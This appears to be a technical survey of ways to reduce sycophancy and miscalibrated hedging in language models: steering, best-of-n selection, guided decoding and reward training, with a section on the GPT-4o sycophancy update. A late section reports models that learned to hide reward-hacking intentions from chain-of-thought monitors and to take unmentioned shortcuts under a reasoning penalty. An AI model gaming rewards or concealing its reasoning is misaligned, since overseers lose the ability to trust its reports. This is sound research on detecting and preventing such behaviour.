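Steering too strongly ruins the text. At high strength, Kelkar and colleagues' pacifist vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. Izawa and colleagues studied this collapse for six personas, including sycophancy, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Coherence fell sooner and faster when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one.

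Common tests did not reliably detect when steering made the text incoherent. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even when the text was incoherent. MMLU answers are a single letter, so a model has little opportunity to ramble. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model, did not reliably track the loss of coherence either. Detecting it therefore requires judging complete steered replies for coherence.

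Izawa and colleagues suspected that the usual method changes too much at once, because a layer's full activation vector encodes facts and grammar as well as style. They computed a separate persona vector for the output of each attention head, then measured how much each head contributed to the vector of its whole attention layer. This takes much less compute than choosing heads by causal mediation. In each model, the same three heads in one layer contributed most for all six personas. When they switched off these heads in Qwen, personas requested in the prompt became much weaker, but coherence and MMLU scores held up.

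They then steered only these three heads and measured how far they could change a persona while keeping coherence at or above 80 out of 100. The three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were attempts to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. In both models, the three heads gave the best result for suppressing sycophancy, which is more useful than increasing it.

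The same heads affect humour, passion and flattery, so they seem to control a manner of speaking rather than sycophancy in particular. Steering them may therefore change praise more readily than false agreement, which depends on facts, but Izawa and colleagues did not score the two separately. In two larger models, similar heads were spread over several layers, so steering three heads may not be enough in those models. The evil persona is the closest any of this work comes to manipulation, but a model can manipulate people without sounding malicious.

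### Steering hedges and confidence

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that hedging can also be steered along a direction in a model's activations. They had a judge rate how uncertain a model's answers to trivia questions sounded. To find this direction, they subtracted the average activation for questions with confident-sounding answers from the average for questions with hesitant ones. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding the direction made answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

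Steering by a constant amount would add hedges to right and wrong answers alike. Ji and colleagues therefore used the direction to match an answer's wording to the model's actual uncertainty, which they estimated by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meaning varied. The table shows averages over three sets of questions.

| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
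|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| No answer | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

(The published figures treat every wrong answer before steering as confident.)

Confident errors fell by about a third, but only a third of that drop came from hedging. The rest came from models giving fewer wrong answers, mostly because they declined to answer more often. Judged uncertainty rose mainly in wrong answers. In Llama, it rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for wrong answers and from 0.17 to 0.20 for correct ones.

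Steering that isn't matched to the model's own uncertainty in this way can create unwarranted doubt. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. The unsteered model described the question as unambiguous. With an ambiguity vector added, it described the question as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although the word "current" settles which one is meant. *U-Space* (2026) also applied an ambiguity direction during part of a model's reasoning, and the model's confidence in that part fell.

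Steering can also change whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 500 multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They built a confidence vector from 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

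Steering added no knowledge to the model, so only about half of the extra answers were correct. For every 100 questions, the published rates imply about 20 right and 14 wrong answers at the cautious end of the steering range, and 50 right and 43 wrong at the confident end.

Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis to ask how the push worked. It might change the model's confidence, or it might change the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. The share of the effect that passes through confidence is

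(effect of steering on confidence × effect of confidence on abstention) / total effect

The first product was −0.55 and the total effect was −0.82, so confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect. Changes in the decision rule accounted for 26.2%.

This split depends on how the researchers measured confidence, which was the change in the probability of the model's best answer minus the change in the probability of the option to abstain. The model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the measure includes part of the outcome it is supposed to explain. The 67.1% is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks. Abstention clearly did change, but the model was choosing among five digits, not writing hedged prose.

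A third experiment shows that steering can make a model abstain when it is already uncertain, but does little to prevent confident mistakes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters towards "unknown" as they answered trivia questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answer changed from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. They also rose by 1 to 7 points on questions the models had answered correctly.

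### Directions that detect a trait but steer badly

The direction that best detects a trait can be a poor choice for steering. Suppose one number in an activation vector contains the trait plus noise, and a second number contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But when steering along that direction, part of the push goes to the second number, which has no effect on the trait. For the same total push, the first number moves only 71% as far as it would if it were pushed alone. Steering along the difference of means puts the whole push on the first number, because the trait doesn't change the second number's average.

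*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the steering effects of directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For positive and negative sentiment, the best detecting direction steered about as well as the difference of means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that reading a property from activations is evidence of correlation, while a claim of control needs an intervention.

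Even a good direction works better on some prompts than on others. Shafran and Geva explain this by writing the effect of a small push as a product of three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the rest of the model reacts to movement along the direction. Responsiveness depends on how much probability the model already gives, in that context, to words that express the concept. It is low when those words are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between the words that steering makes more likely and the words that express the concept.

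When capacity was low but responsiveness and alignment were high, the steering effect shrank by 84%. Low responsiveness shrank it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it, so that a vector for a concept suppressed the concept. The best direction for a concept also changed with the context, and in most of the models the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed sycophancy vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, and it may do little in one that leaves no room for praise.

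Shafran and Geva used this analysis to improve probes for steering by restricting each probe to directions with high capacity. This raised median steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. These results concern the probability of particular words, so they apply more directly to compliments and hedges than to false agreement.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

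Asking a model to behave differently is much simpler than steering it, and it also works better on the *AXBENCH* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tested 500 concepts on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

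| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the worst methods for steering, although it was among the best for detection. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the difference of means stayed at about 0.24 on average. Prompting's advantage may therefore be even greater in today's leading models, although two small models can't establish a trend.

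AxBench is a hard test for steering because many of its concepts are topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that the model has to mention in replies about something else. In Athmaram and colleagues' experiment, steering towards a topic also failed to bring it into the text. Tone and agreement may be easier to steer, and steering has compared better with prompting in newer studies of sycophancy. In Genadi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, steering selected attention heads worked better than an instruction to stay truthful. In Bohacek and colleagues' study, the best version of steering did as well as the better of two instructions.

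A clear advantage of steering is that it can work against the prompt. Izawa and colleagues suppressed sycophancy while the system prompt instructed the model to be sycophantic. Steering three heads still scored about 91 out of 100 for suppression in both models, with coherence of at least 80. A developer with access to the model's activations could therefore use steering to set a limit that customers' system prompts can't easily remove.

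## Selecting and training on whole responses

A developer can use the scores of finished replies to improve a model's output, rather than only to check the effects of steering its activations. The developer can have the model write several replies and keep the one with the best score, or train the model to write high-scoring replies more often.

### Keeping the best of several replies

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n replies to the same prompt, a judge model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change, so this also works with closed models.

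If 80% of a model's replies to a prompt flatter the user, 16 samples will include at least one candid reply to select about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Selection is much less useful when a trait is almost universal. If 99.9% of replies flatter, 16 samples will include a candid one only 1.6% of the time.

Selection also keeps the output fairly close to what the model would have written anyway. Researchers measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that users now see. For best-of-n it is at most

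log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, however long the reply is. Training and steering can move a model much further because their effects add up over tokens. A shift of 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens comes to 10 nats.

The 97% figure holds only if the judge makes no errors. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 would pass 18% of all replies correctly and 12% wrongly, so 40% of the replies it passes would be flattering. Drawing more samples doesn't lower this share, because each reply that passes has the same 40% chance of being flattering.

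### Choosing each word by where it leads

Guided decoding uses the score while the model is still writing. It makes each possible next token more or less likely according to V, the expected trait score of the finished reply. If the score is 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for a candid one, the rule is

new probability = old probability × (1 − V after the token) / (1 − V before the token)

In this example, a model is choosing between three opening words, and V is 0.76 before it writes anything.

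| Opening word | Old probability | V after the word | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| "Your" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The word "What" is harmless in itself, but it becomes less likely because it so often leads to "What a brilliant idea". If V were known exactly, applying the rule at every token would remove all flattering replies and leave the candid ones in their original proportions. When 80% of replies flatter, removing them shifts the distribution of replies by log 5, or 1.6 nats.

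In practice V has to be estimated. Estimating it with 20 rollouts for each of 20 candidate tokens would take 400 rollouts to choose one token. A trained predictor takes far less computation, but its errors affect every choice. Kortukov and colleagues reduced the number of choices by using their probes to select whole sentences.

Many scores have more than two levels. For these, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for favouring replies with a high reward r:

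new p(y | x) is proportional to p(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

The number β sets how strongly the reward counts. Guided decoding can approximate this distribution by weighting each possible next token by the average of e^(βr) over the ways the reply could end. Training with a reward targets the same distribution by changing the model's weights instead.

### One score for every token

The basic training method is the policy gradient. The model writes a reply, receives a reward R for the whole of it, and changes its weights in proportion to

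(R − b) × [∇ log p(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of one token. The baseline b is typically the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. If four replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Training then multiplies the ∇ term of every token in the first reply by 0.4, including "the" and the commas, which makes those tokens more likely. It multiplies the terms in the last reply by −0.4, which makes those tokens less likely.

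Over thousands of replies, training's effects mostly cancel for words that are equally common in good and bad replies. The model learns whatever tends to accompany a high reward, which may be the trait, its vocabulary or something else correlated with it. Suppose half of all replies flatter, and exclamation marks appear in 70% of the flattering replies and 30% of the candid ones. If candid replies get a reward of 1 and flattering replies get 0, replies with exclamation marks average 0.3 and those without average 0.7. Training will therefore discourage exclamation marks at first, even if the judge ignores them.

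With an accurate judge this is only a side effect, because a flattering reply without exclamation marks still gets no reward. But if the judge partly relies on exclamation marks, dropping them may be the easiest way for the model to get more reward, and it can go on flattering in a calmer tone. Crediting each sentence with its own change in V would be more precise, but would require many rollouts for every training reply.

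### How raters' preferences become sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward. The usual reward model assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters' choices favour a reply that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it, the endorsing reply's reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Under the formula for favouring high rewards, this difference multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that endorsed the belief in 30% of replies would do so in 39% when β is 1 and in 68% when β is 4. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The increase is smaller when a model is confident of the facts.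 If it endorsed the belief in only 1% of replies, it would do so in just 5% when β is 4.

Raters do seem to have such a preference, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave endorsing replies higher ratings for quality.

Sycophancy can also increase when the reward model favours corrections on average. Suppose 70% of replies correct the user and all score 1. Of the 30% that endorse the belief, nine in ten score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 4. The endorsing replies average only 0.4, yet best-of-n selection has this effect:

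| Samples (n) | Chosen replies that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 64 | 86% |

Drawing a few samples helps because most endorsing replies score badly. With many samples, one of the rare charming ones usually appears and is selected. Shapira and colleagues show that increasing β in training can cause the same reversal, so a test under light optimisation may not predict behaviour under heavy optimisation. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the resulting changes in behaviour appeared in every configuration.

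They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with 60% of raters, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would stay at its original 30%. To go below that, developers would need a larger penalty and would need to know which users are wrong, because penalizing all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

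Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major training checkpoint of three open models. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pre-training and of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, since optimisation can only amplify replies the model already gives. But Zehr's results suggest that correcting the preference data alone would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

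### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

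OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward scores an endorsing reply 0.4 lower than a candid one, and the reward from user ratings scores it 0.6 higher. An equally weighted average of the two scores the endorsing reply 0.1 higher.

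This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the user ratings. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the reward and the test.

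OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous model the next day, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Training against sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to subtract a judge's sycophancy score from the reward. The training examples matter as much as the score, because if the user is wrong in every example, a model can get the full reward by always contradicting the user. Adding an equal number of examples in which the user is right halves the reward for this strategy.

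In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward meant to teach a model to ignore pressure that comes without evidence but respond when the evidence changes. Its five terms cover resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. They trained five models in two phases with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a form of policy-gradient training that compares replies to the same prompt.

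Sycophancy fell on all their measures. On SycophancyEval, a separate set of tests, it fell by up to 17 percentage points when the prompt suggested an answer in advance, a form of pressure that the training hadn't included. This is good evidence that the models learned more than the wording of the training prompts. Removing reward terms one at a time showed that each affected a different aspect of behaviour. That makes the reward easier to adjust, but it doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit within a reply, because every token still receives the same total if the terms are added together.

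A reward that needs no answer key could extend this training to personal advice. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring survey answers when nobody can check them. In the original method, people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and answers that are more common than predicted earn a reward. If people collectively predict that 25% will give an answer and 40% do, that answer earns log(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. When the answers are samples from a model, many may share the same bias, so an unexpectedly common answer can still be wrong.

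Training can also make a model too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods for reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. Developers therefore need to test whether the model still accepts valid corrections and still agrees with users who were right from the start.

Training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. Li and colleagues, who proposed the three-part rule for identifying sycophancy, cite this result. The study trained models to be warm, not to be less sycophantic, so it doesn't show that training against sycophancy makes a model cold. A developer can check for that by scoring warmth and false agreement separately before and after training.

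These methods target sycophancy, and the same reward would not work for hedging, because penalizing hedges would teach a model to sound certain and rewarding caution would teach it to hedge everything. The faithfulness score, which compares a response's wording with the model's confidence, would be a better reward, but estimating that confidence takes extra samples. For manipulation, a reward based on users' approval is especially risky because a response can win approval by influencing the user.

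### When the detector becomes the target

Developers can also include a probe's score in the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) does this to discourage behaviour that RLHF doesn't penalise enough. A probe may detect sycophancy that a judge misses, but training rewards the model for lowering the probe's score, whether or not it becomes less sycophantic. If the probe uses the activations of the model in training, that model can change how it represents sycophancy. Even when the probe uses a separate, fixed model that processes the finished text, the model in training can still find wording that the probe misclassifies.

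The same problem affects monitors of the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI researchers studied this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), on coding tasks where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. GPT-4o could detect such cheating by reading the reasoning of stronger models. Adding this monitor to the reward made models more capable and better behaved under light optimisation, but under stronger optimisation they learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

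Something similar happened at Google by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that make the result more worrying. Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. A developer who monitored only the model's words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

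In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small, was not part of any production model's training, and concerned shortcuts, not sycophancy. But a model under a similar penalty could learn to omit "the user is a professor, so I should agree" from its reasoning and still agree.

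Developers should keep some measures out of training. A developer might train with one judge, then evaluate the model with human raters, a different judge and pairs of prompts that describe the same quarrel from each side. Suppose the training judge and the human raters both label 50% of responses sycophantic before training. If the judge labels 10% sycophantic afterwards and the raters label 40%, most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the judge.

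A measure can lose its independence even if it is never used in the reward. A developer who trains 16 versions of a model and releases the one with the best evaluation score is doing best-of-16 selection on that evaluation. The final check therefore needs data that was not used to train the model or choose the version.

### Cost, reversibility and precision compared with steering

| Method | Main cost | How to undo it | What it can change by mistake |
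|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 replies and 16 judgements for every request | Stop selecting | Favours replies that the judge misclassifies |
| Guided decoding | Estimates of V throughout each reply | Stop reweighting | Avoids words that V wrongly associates with the trait |
| Training on a reward | Many scored replies in advance, little or nothing afterwards | Restore the old weights | Anything that tends to accompany a high reward |
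| Steering | Finding a vector, then one addition per token | Remove the vector | Anything else the direction affects |

Steering needs access to activations but adds almost no computation to each reply. It is a good choice when a developer wants an adjustable limit on a trait and has a direction that works across many prompts. But a fixed vector pushes the model the same way whether or not the user is right, so it is better suited to reducing excessive praise than false agreement.

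Of these methods, only training can teach a model to treat true and false claims differently without extra computation for each reply, and it requires training examples and a judge that distinguish the two. Best-of-n can also treat them differently if its judge can tell them apart, and it is easier to test because the developer can inspect both the chosen and the rejected replies. If selection works well, the developer can fine-tune the model on the chosen replies. This removes the need to generate 16 replies to every request, but it also trains the model on any mistakes the judge made.
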